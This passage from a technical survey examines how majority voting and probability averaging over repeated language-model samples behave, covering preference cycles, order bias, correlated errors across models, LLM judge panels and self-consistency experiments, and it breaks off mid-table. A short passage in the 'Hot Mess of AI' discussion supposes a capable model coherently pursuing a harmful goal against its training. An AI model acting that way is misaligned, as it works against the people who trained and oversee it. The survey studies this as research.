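When votes are nearly tied, the majority choices can form a cycle even if the model has a consistent ranking. Suppose copies pick A over B, B over C and A over C, each 51% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so with enough votes the majority will almost certainly rank A first, B second and C third. But the majority choices form a cycle about 24% of the time with 101 votes on each pair, 19% of the time with 1,001 and still 5% of the time with 6,800. A researcher who polled 101 copies on each pair could therefore mistake sampling noise for a cyclic preference.

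When only one pair of options is close, a majority vote is more likely to produce a coherent ranking in the wrong order than a cycle. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, drew random samples from a 1976 survey of German voters in which the two leading parties were about two percentage points apart. The majority winner in samples of 2,000 voters matched the survey's winner only about 81% of the time, but the samples almost never produced a cycle.

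Seeing no cycle in a sample is also only slight evidence that weak stochastic transitivity holds. Toyoda therefore reverses the usual test, assuming a violation until the data rule one out. The test becomes reliable once the number of comparisons per pair is large relative to log(m)/Δ², where m is the number of options and Δ is now the distance between the true probabilities and the nearest violation. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly as options are added but steeply as pairs get closer to a tie.

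### Averaging probabilities

Averaging has an advantage over voting when the answers are probabilities. If each copy's probabilities for rain, snow and dry weather add up to 1, so do the averages. If each copy's probability for "rain or snow" equals the sum of its probabilities for rain and for snow, the same is true of the averages. An average of coherent probability distributions is therefore coherent, however much the copies disagree. A majority vote on coherent rankings can be incoherent, as the mixed rankings show.

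The guarantee does not hold for every way of combining probabilities. Suppose three copies each give 80% to a different kind of weather and 10% to each of the other two. The median for each kind of weather is 10%, and the three medians add up to only 30%.

Averaging conditional probabilities separately can also give incoherent results. Suppose one copy gives a 90% chance of a storm and a 90% chance of a power cut if there is a storm. It should then give an 81% chance of both. Another copy gives 10% and 10%, and so a 1% chance of both. The averages are 50%, 50% and 41%, but the first two imply a 25% chance of both. The averaged distribution is coherent, but it implies an 82% chance of a power cut given a storm (0.41 divided by 0.5), rather than the 50% from averaging the two conditional answers.

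Averaging also cannot fix probabilities that are incoherent on average. Suppose separate copies of a model are asked for the probability of an event and of its negation, and their mean answers are 0.65 and 0.45, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum of one pair has a standard deviation of 0.14 and is sometimes below 1. With 100 answers to each question, the two averages almost always add up to between 1.07 and 1.13, and their sum approaches 1.1 as the number of answers grows.

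At those averaged prices, a Dutch book costs the model 10 cents on each pair of one-dollar bets. Single answers are somewhat worse. If the variation follows a bell curve, the total is too high or too low by 14 cents on average.

### Biases that depend on wording or order

The probability that a copy picks A depends on the prompt, so a majority vote among copies that all read the same prompt converges to the choice they make most often on that prompt. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time when A comes first but only 40% of the time when B comes first. If one copy answers each version, the two choices conflict 56% of the time. If a majority vote answers each version, the conflict rate approaches 100% as the number of copies grows, because the vote picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first.

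Such a bias can create a cycle or reverse a whole ranking. Suppose the same 80% and 40% apply to A against B, B against C and A against C, so that the model favours the letter earlier in the alphabet 60% of the time, averaged over both orders. Each majority below is taken over an unlimited number of votes.

| How the prompts name the options | Voted choices |
|---|---|
| A before B, B before C, A before C | the ranking ABC |
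| A before B, B before C, C before A | a cycle |
| B before A, C before B, C before A | the ranking CBA |
| each pair in both orders equally often | the ranking ABC |

A researcher who used only the prompts in the third row would see perfect repeatability and coherence, with no sign that the opposite order gives the opposite ranking. Song and colleagues found a related effect in their 20 models. Their stricter transitivity conditions require choice probabilities of at least 75% or 90%, and far fewer sets of choices met these conditions when they averaged each model's probabilities over the two orders than when they looked at each order separately.

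Using both orders cancels the bias towards the first-named option in the example because that bias is equally strong for every option. If it is stronger for some options than for others, it may not cancel. Wording is harder to balance because the possible ways to phrase a question can't all be listed, whereas a pair has only two orders. Even notation can matter. Song and colleagues found that 78% of sets of choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity when the prompt gave the odds of winning as percentages, and 70% when it gave them as fractions.

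Pooling votes across wordings can create a cycle even when the votes within each wording are coherent. If every copy ranks the options ABC under one wording, BCA under another and CAB under a third, each wording gives a consistent ranking. But when the three wordings are weighted equally, the pooled vote favors A over B, B over C and C over A, each by a two-thirds majority. Some methods avoid the cycle by forcing the combined choices into a single ranking, but they must then overrule at least one of those majorities.

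## How often models make the same mistakes

How much voting among copies can help depends on how often they get the same questions wrong. Most available measurements compare models from different companies, because public leaderboards already hold hundreds of models' answers to the same questions. A few studies have sampled one model many times, and these show how far the figures for different models apply to copies.

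### Copies and different models on the same questions

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, compared shared and individual errors directly. They used Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. Fifteen open models answered 529 of these about 350 times each. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and split each error into two parts: the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and the individual answer's deviation from that average.

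For the median model, error shared by all its copies made up 91% of the variance in error across questions. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two copies of one model and 0.59 for two different models. By the formula for the effective number of votes, 30 copies count as 1.1 independent voters and 30 different models as 1.65. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If each copy's error had been equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

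On any one question, though, the copies' deviations from their shared average were practically uncorrelated, as theory predicts. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tended to get right together on some passes through a test and wrong together on others. Such groups appeared only when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt, not when the model's answers were independent draws.

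Fortuna and Bertalanič used fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found a similar gap with stronger models. Repeated samples of the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for six different models of similar accuracy. Combining three different models beat combining three samples of the best one by about 2.7 percentage points on average.

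There is a mathematical reason to expect this ordering. If all answers are independent draws on each question, the error correlation between two models can't exceed the geometric mean of the correlations each has with its own copies. So if two models correlate at 0.4, copies of at least one of them correlate at 0.4 or more. Correlations between different models therefore set a minimum for copies but no maximum. They also leave out mistakes peculiar to one model, which other models can outvote but its own copies can't.

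A model can give the same wrong answer almost every time it is asked a question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, with the three options in random order and the relevant passage left out. On three of the nine, the model picked the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Mistakes are understandable without the passage, but its absence doesn't explain why nearly every copy made the same one.

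### Agreement on the same wrong answer

Error correlation measures whether two models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer. The difference matters because the right answer can win a vote with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among different answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two different models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, such pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched one third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

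Some of the agreement comes from models sharing a company or an architecture. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, models from the same company agreed 7 points more often, and models with the same architecture agreed 8 points more often. On Helm, which lists no architectures, models from the same company agreed only 2 points more often. Accuracy had a separate effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often on Helm and 5 points more often on HuggingFace. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, even though they have no publicly known connection.

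Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the models' ratings with their own. They treated the difference between the two ratings as the model's error, so "error" here means disagreement with one team's subjective judgment. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65.

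*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that also used the probabilities a model assigns to each option. Their measure, CAPA, starts with the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. It then subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

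CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each give the right option a probability of 0.8 on average, and every question has four options. By chance they would agree on the right option 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), or about 65% in total. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means complete agreement. For two copies of one model, the observed agreement is the model's repeatability, so a model that is nearly always certain of its answer would score close to 1 with itself.

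Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both of their benchmarks, the more accurate groups had higher CAPA. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, which gave little support to their suspicion that strong models are more similar because their remaining mistakes fall on harder questions. The accuracy trend and the one in Kim and colleagues both come from comparing different models, so neither shows that copies of a stronger model share more of their errors than copies of a weaker one.

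### Nine judges, two votes

Developers often use language models to judge other models' output, and sometimes use a panel of models from several companies in the hope that their biases will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Each judge read two statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer.

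Kohli recorded each judge's wrong answers as 1 and right answers as 0, then correlated these records for all 36 pairs of judges. On the main set of 1,000 items, called MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39, so the effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The same calculation gave four to six effective votes for ten human annotators. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

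To measure how much shared errors reduce accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that had the same individual error rates but made errors independently. Their majority vote was right 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real panel's. The table shows the simulated accuracy, the panel's actual accuracy and the results of two attempts to improve on a plain majority vote. SNLI is a similar task, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible, and RewardBench asks which of two responses is better.

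| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Reliability inferred from agreement (Dawid–Skene) | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by known accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Independent judges (predicted) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

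The Dawid–Skene method has no answer key and treats agreement with other judges as a sign of reliability, so it overrates judges that share an error. Weighting judges by their known accuracy did little better, and neither method closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

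The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets and practically tied on the fourth. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the single judge, because Kohli needed the correct answers to know which judge was best. Still, the single judge's 6.5-point lead on SNLI is too large to be luck.

Kohli attributes only 7% of the 22-point gap to some items being harder than others. However, the simulation measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. Items that people find easy may be hard for every model, and differences in how hard items are for models make the errors of copies correlate. So the result rules out difficulty for people as the main explanation of the gap, but not difficulty for models.

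Judges from different companies were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same company, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.39 compared with 0.44. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. The judges ran at temperature 0, so nine copies of any one of them would have counted as practically a single vote.

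A trained rule for choosing among several models' answers can sometimes beat the best model. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), seven different models counted as 2.6 effective votes. The best of them was right 95.3% of the time, and the trained rule reached 96.2%. At least one model was right on 99.8% of the questions, so the rule gained 0.9 of a possible 4.5 percentage points over the best model.

### When every answer is wrong

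A rule that picks one of the answers it receives can't be right if all of them are wrong. Chen writes β for the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. A vote or a router (a program that decides which model should answer) can therefore be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. Its accuracy can exceed that of the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β.

Pairwise error correlations don't reveal β. Imagine two pools of three models, each answering four questions with two possible answers.

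| Question | Models that are wrong in the first pool | Models that are wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair of models is wrong together on one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. In the first pool, at least one model is right on every question, so the ceiling is 100%, but a majority vote gets only question 1 right. In the second pool, the ceiling is 75% and a majority vote reaches it.

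Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. The best model was right 83.6% of the time, so a router that always picked a model with the right answer would have scored 11.2 points higher. A statistical model that Chen fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted joint failure on only 2.3% of problems. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were so few joint failures, but the result was similar on 63 hard programming problems, where 18 models all failed on five.

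Multiple-choice questions can hide joint failure, because with enough models, one of them is likely to hit on the right option. For each of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen asked 79 such questions without the options, there were ten that every model got wrong. Having a right answer among the models' responses is also of little use without a way to identify it. On a mix of mostly easy benchmarks, perfect routing of questions to models would have added 4.4 points to the best model's score, but none of Chen's four routers achieved more than a small fraction of that gain.

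For copies, the ceiling is usually far above what a vote achieves. In the earlier example of a model facing a mix of easy and hard questions, eleven copies are all wrong on about 0.15% of the questions, so the ceiling is above 99.8%, but their majority is right less than 70% of the time. With unlimited samples, the ceiling rises to the share of questions on which the model has any chance of being right, while a majority vote gets only those on which that chance is better than even.

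The ceiling doesn't apply to methods that can produce an answer no model gave. Averaging estimates of 90 and 110 gives 100, which may be right even if neither estimate was. Averaging probabilities can do the same for multiple choice. Suppose one model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and another gives them 5%, 45% and 50%. Neither model would choose B, but B has the highest average probability. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), which studied pairs of models, found that such cases contribute a negligible amount in practice.

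### An error floor for correlated models

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived a limit on what even the best possible rule can achieve with unlimited models, on questions with two possible answers. They imagine that each model has a hidden score on each question, which follows a bell curve, and errs when the score falls below a threshold. The score combines a part that all the models share with a part of the model's own. If every model has accuracy α and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ, the error rate can't fall below

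Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For models that are each right 80% of the time, the floor is 9% when ρ is 0.4 and 17% when ρ is 0.8. This is the limit on an unlimited vote of copies again, except that Liu's result allows a wide range of values for a given accuracy and correlation. The formula gives a single figure only because it assumes a bell curve.

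Turkmen and colleagues converted medical questions to true-or-false form and estimated correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between models of the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models of different families. These are correlations between hidden scores, which run higher than correlations between actual errors. On Chen's mathematics problems, for instance, the average correlation was 0.78 for hidden scores and 0.53 for actual errors. Comparing figures from different papers can therefore be badly misleading if one paper reports the first kind and another reports the second.

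The two papers disagree about whether the bell-curve model works. In Turkmen and colleagues' data, it closely matched how many of 12 models were wrong at once, but in Chen's data it predicted less than half of the joint failures. Chen found that this shortfall was absent for pairs of models and grew with the size of the pool, and that joint failure almost disappeared on multiple-choice questions. Both findings may therefore be right for their own settings.

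### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious possible cause of shared errors is overlapping training data. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some train on text that other models wrote. But developers rarely disclose their data, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation. Architecture seems to matter less. Goel and colleagues included models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse. The trend they found was stronger in models that had been through instruction tuning, so this form of post-training may be a third cause.

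Post-training can narrow what a model produces. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard method of training on human preferences greatly over-represents the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two synonyms, and the original model uses both equally often. If the method's penalty for moving away from the original model is set at 0.1, the ideal trained model uses the preferred word 98% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters also favour responses the original model was already likely to produce, even among equally correct ones. It also reports that narrowing isn't inevitable, since some models vary more than the data they are meant to imitate.

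The best-known evidence that models' output lacks variety comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 on 79% of requests. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers suggest shared data pipelines and training on other models' output as possible explanations, but say the causes remain unclear.

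Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two responses to the same request will look alike. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. In a new test with 15 models, 80% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. These responses show shared habits rather than errors, and a habit does harm only where it leads to a wrong answer or an incoherent choice.

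No study here varied one cause while holding the others fixed, though this hardly matters for copies, which share them all.

### Ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys

Some apparent errors are really faults in the test, since good models will all "fail" in the same way if the answer key is wrong. Bradley examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 different models had chosen the same option and been marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find suspect items in seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items their method ranked most suspicious, 95% had faulty labels.

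Mislabelled and ambiguous questions probably explain only a small part of the correlation between models' errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Kohli repeated the calculation on the 179 items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, which should exclude most ambiguous cases, and the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent votes.

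Estimates of joint failure are more vulnerable to wrong answer keys, since they can depend on a handful of questions. If five of the 17 mathematics problems that all of Chen's models got wrong had faulty keys, β would fall from 5.2% to 3.6%. Faulty keys can also mislead studies of copies of a single model, because when every copy correctly answers a mislabelled question, the result looks like a systematic error.

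## Experiments on repeated sampling and voting

Correlated errors limit what voting can achieve. Researchers have tested voting directly by sampling one model many times and comparing the combined answer with a single one. Voting brought large gains in some tests and none in others, and the result depended mostly on whether the model's most common answer was right.

### Early gains on arithmetic and reasoning

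Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 and tested it on four language models, one of them in two versions, all now long obsolete. The table compares a single chain of reasoning at temperature 0 with a vote over 40 samples, on the grade-school math problems and on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some reasoning.

| Model | Math, single answer | Math, vote | StrategyQA, single answer | StrategyQA, vote |
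|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3, older version | 14.6% | 23.4% | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-3, newer version | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

Every model gained on both sets, and each gained more on the math problems. This fits Wang and colleagues' idea that voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A wrong answer to a math problem can be any number, but a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. PaLM's six-point gain on StrategyQA means that voting helped more on the questions the model usually got right than it hurt on the rest.

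Voting made little or no difference when a model did not tend to give the right answer. Asked whether a coin was still heads up after four possible flips, UL2 was right 50.4% of the time with a single answer and 50.5% with a vote. Asked to join the last letters of four words, it scored zero with either method.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) puts the typical gain from self-consistency at 5% to 20% on benchmarks of this kind. Wang and colleagues' figures don't quite isolate the effect of voting, because they use a run at temperature 0 as the baseline, and such a run may be more or less accurate than an average sampled run.

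### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ran models at least 30 times on each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias² measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out completely on average.

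Answers to a multiple-choice question can be scored by squared error. The chosen option counts as 1 and every other option as 0, so a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2. If a model gives the right answer on 60% of runs and one particular wrong answer on the other 40%, its average error is 0.8. Its average answer puts 0.6 on the right option and 0.4 on the wrong one, so bias² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The remaining 0.48 is variance, and error-incoherence is 0.48/0.8, or 60%. If the model is right on 90% of runs, error-incoherence is 90%. Whenever the answers are split between the right option and a single wrong one, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers, so a very good model can have high error-incoherence.

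The researchers' main figures use an error measure based on the logarithms of probabilities, but they found similar patterns with squared error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. Models reason longer on hard questions, but that doesn't fully explain the rise. When the researchers divided the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

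The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the trend was noisy and either flat or reversed. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as network size increased, but bias fell faster.

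Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions with four options each. Each answer gave a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities within ensembles of up to 32 answers, then compared ten non-overlapping ensembles of each size. Variance was inversely proportional to ensemble size, and bias did not change.

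For the example model that is right 60% of the time, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.015 and leave bias² at 0.32, so error-incoherence would fall from 60% to about 4%. For squared error, averaging independent samples always reduces variance and leaves bias unchanged, as in the river estimates, so the test mainly confirms that o4-mini's samples behaved like independent draws. An ensemble with low error-incoherence still makes errors, but it makes the same ones each time.

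Unlike averaging, a majority vote changes the bias. With unlimited votes, the majority answer from the model that is right 60% of the time is always right, and bias² drops from 0.32 to 0. If the model is right only 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the majority answer is always wrong, and bias² rises from 0.72 to 2.

Hägele and colleagues point out that ensembling is impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it usually can't reset the world between attempts. An agent can draft an email 32 times and combine the drafts, but it can't send 32 emails and average the results. Variance also tends to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. Ensembling is therefore hard to use in the setting where the researchers expect the most erratic failures.

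### Is a rock coherent?

The study originally called its measure simply "incoherence". Critics objected that the name was misleading because a rock, or a broken model that gives the same output for every input, would count as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, accepted this for the broken model but replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies an objective for it and a way to compare its results with ideal ones.

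Critics also imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Its error-incoherence would be close to 1, but they thought it could still coherently pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that, unless the model had been trained towards a harmful goal, this would still be a better position to be in, because any goal it pursued against its training would vary between runs and over time.

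The critics were right to object to the name "incoherence". The model that answers "A" to every question has an error incoherence of zero, yet its choices between tea, coffee and juice form a cycle. Sohl-Dickstein replied by defending the measure as a way to describe mistakes relative to a target, which is different from testing whether choices fit together. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the measure "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

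### Five voting rules on questions without a checker

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked whether voting makes models more truthful when no program can check the answers. They used five open models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, and four sets of questions with two possible answers:

- 100 factual questions from a set called BoolQ
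- 100 short scenarios from Com2Sense, which either make sense or don't
- 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam
- 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended

The researchers asked each model for plain answers, answers with a confidence rating, and predictions of how language models would answer. For each kind of prompt, they drew 25 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. This let them compare five rules for choosing an answer: a majority vote, the single most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and a rule called "surprisingly popular".

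The surprisingly popular rule chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose voters are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Of these voters, 80% say yes and expect 95% to say yes. The other 20% correctly say no, but expect 80% to say yes. On average, voters predict that 92% will say yes, but only 80% do, so the rule chooses "no". The rule needs an informed minority that foresees the majority's mistake. Copies of one model seem unlikely to contain such a minority, because they all have the same knowledge.

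None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample, and neither did pooling all five models into a panel of 125 votes. The table gives the average accuracy of single samples at temperature 1.0, and then the accuracy of a majority vote.

| Model | BoolQ | Humanity's Last Exam | Forecasts | Com2Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1% → 61.0% | 27.3% → 28.7% | 52.6% → 53.8% | not reported |
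| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% → 79.9% | 10.1% → 11.7% | 50.1% → 49.3% | 62.5% → 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% → 80.0% | 11.7% → 8.7% | 49.3% → 45.4% | 65.0% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% → 77.0% | 28.2% → 25.1% | 49.8% → 50.0% | 51.7% → 28.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% → 69.9% | 21.4% → 20.2% | 51.8% → 52.1% | 75.6% → 77.1% |

The models were guessing on the forecasts, so a vote among them was also a guess. On Humanity's Last Exam they did far worse than a coin flip, so they must have leaned towards the wrong answer on most questions. Picking the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule's choice was right 80% of the time on that exam, but did no better than chance on the other sets.

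The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a vote's accuracy is about eight to ten points, which is more than PaLM gained on StrategyQA. The basic prompts also called for "just YES or NO", whereas Wang and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning before answering. Written reasoning gives samples more ways to differ, so the result may not apply to self-consistency in its usual form.

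The large drops on Com2Sense are puzzling. GPT-OSS-120B averages 65% on single samples, but its vote scores 41%. Even if its samples are always right on the questions the vote gets right, they must be right about 40% of the time on the questions the vote gets wrong. With a split that close, two batches of 25 samples produce different majorities about a quarter of the time, so about 15 majorities should change on this model's 100 questions. But only six changed between the two temperatures across all four models. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the researchers collected or scored the answers.

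### The evidence for shared errors in the same study

Across all four sets, only 2.9% of modal answers changed between the two temperatures. Temperature never changes which of two one-word answers is more likely, so the modal answer should rarely change even if a higher temperature made errors more independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that sampling at a higher temperature does not make errors independent. The result confirms that copies lean toward the same answer on each question and that temperature won't remove this leaning.

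The researchers also took 200 samples on each of 128 mathematics problems from two sets, MATH (a collection of competition problems) and AIME (an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999). Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the MATH problems and 4% to 76% of the AIME problems. On the problems where the most common answer was wrong, it accounted for 65–87% of all wrong answers on MATH and 20–63% on AIME.

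These percentages leave out every problem that the vote got right. Votes often fail because many samples give the same wrong answer, so wrong answers may well be more scattered on the problems where the vote succeeded. The AIME figures also show that a wrong answer can win even when wrong answers are fairly scattered, if the right answer is rare enough.

In another test, the models read 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and had to choose A, B, C or D after each one. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of different models agreed noticeably more often than chance. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa already accounts for how often each model chose each letter overall, so the models must have responded to the individual strings in similar ways, perhaps by choosing a letter that appeared in them. Shared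 factual knowledge can't explain this. But the test compared different models on meaningless questions, so it doesn't measure how often copies of one model share a real mistake.

### Does voting need a verifier?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting succeeds in mathematics "because verifiers can filter out wrong answers", not because agreement is a sign of truth. A verifier is a procedure that checks a proposed answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

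Wang and colleagues' results contradict this. They used no verifier, calling their method "entirely unsupervised", and consulted the answer key only to score the results. PaLM still gained 18 points on math problems from a plain vote, and the newer GPT-3 gained as much. Both also gained about six points on StrategyQA's yes/no questions, again without a verifier. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the conference version of the study, says that choosing the most frequent answer can work well for problems "where answers can be checked". The answers to these problems can be checked, but a majority vote doesn't check them.

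The results make more sense if the success of voting depends on whether the right answer is the one the model gives most often. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for the Qwen model and 66% for the Llama model, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

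Voting can lower accuracy on most problems and still raise the average, because the losses are smaller than the gains. It can lower accuracy by at most 15 points on a problem that the model gets right in 15% of samples. If the model is right in 35% of samples and its mistakes are spread over many different answers, a large vote can add 65 points. The largest loss on any one problem was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70.

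A perfect verifier can pick out the right answer even if only one sample contains it, so it can help on problems where voting fails. But real verifiers pass some wrong answers, and according to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, this caps accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn. Suppose a model is right on 20% of samples, and a verifier passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. For every 100 samples, it passes 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so the first answer to pass is right 83% of the time. Drawing more samples does not raise that figure.

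Checking can also introduce errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes rescues, in which further reasoning or a check replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, from regressions, in which the reverse happens. The study tested three open reasoning models on competition mathematics. When programs written to solve the problems could override the vote, settings with similar overall gains caused different numbers of regressions, so total accuracy alone does not show how many right answers a check has replaced with wrong ones.

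### When agreement is a sign of correctness

When there is no way to check an answer, the size of the majority might still indicate how far to trust it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Each participant wrote their own prompts and put each assigned question to a model 50 times. The questions came from GPQA and AIME.

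Larger majorities were more often right, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between the size of the majority and its correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison. This makes sense, since two wrong answers are more likely to match on a GPQA question, which has only three wrong options, than on an AIME problem, which has hundreds of possible wrong answers.

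The table shows how little agreement could reveal on GPQA. The second row for GPT-4.1 mini comes from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Majority wrong, overall | Cases in which at least 80% of samples agreed | Majority wrong in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
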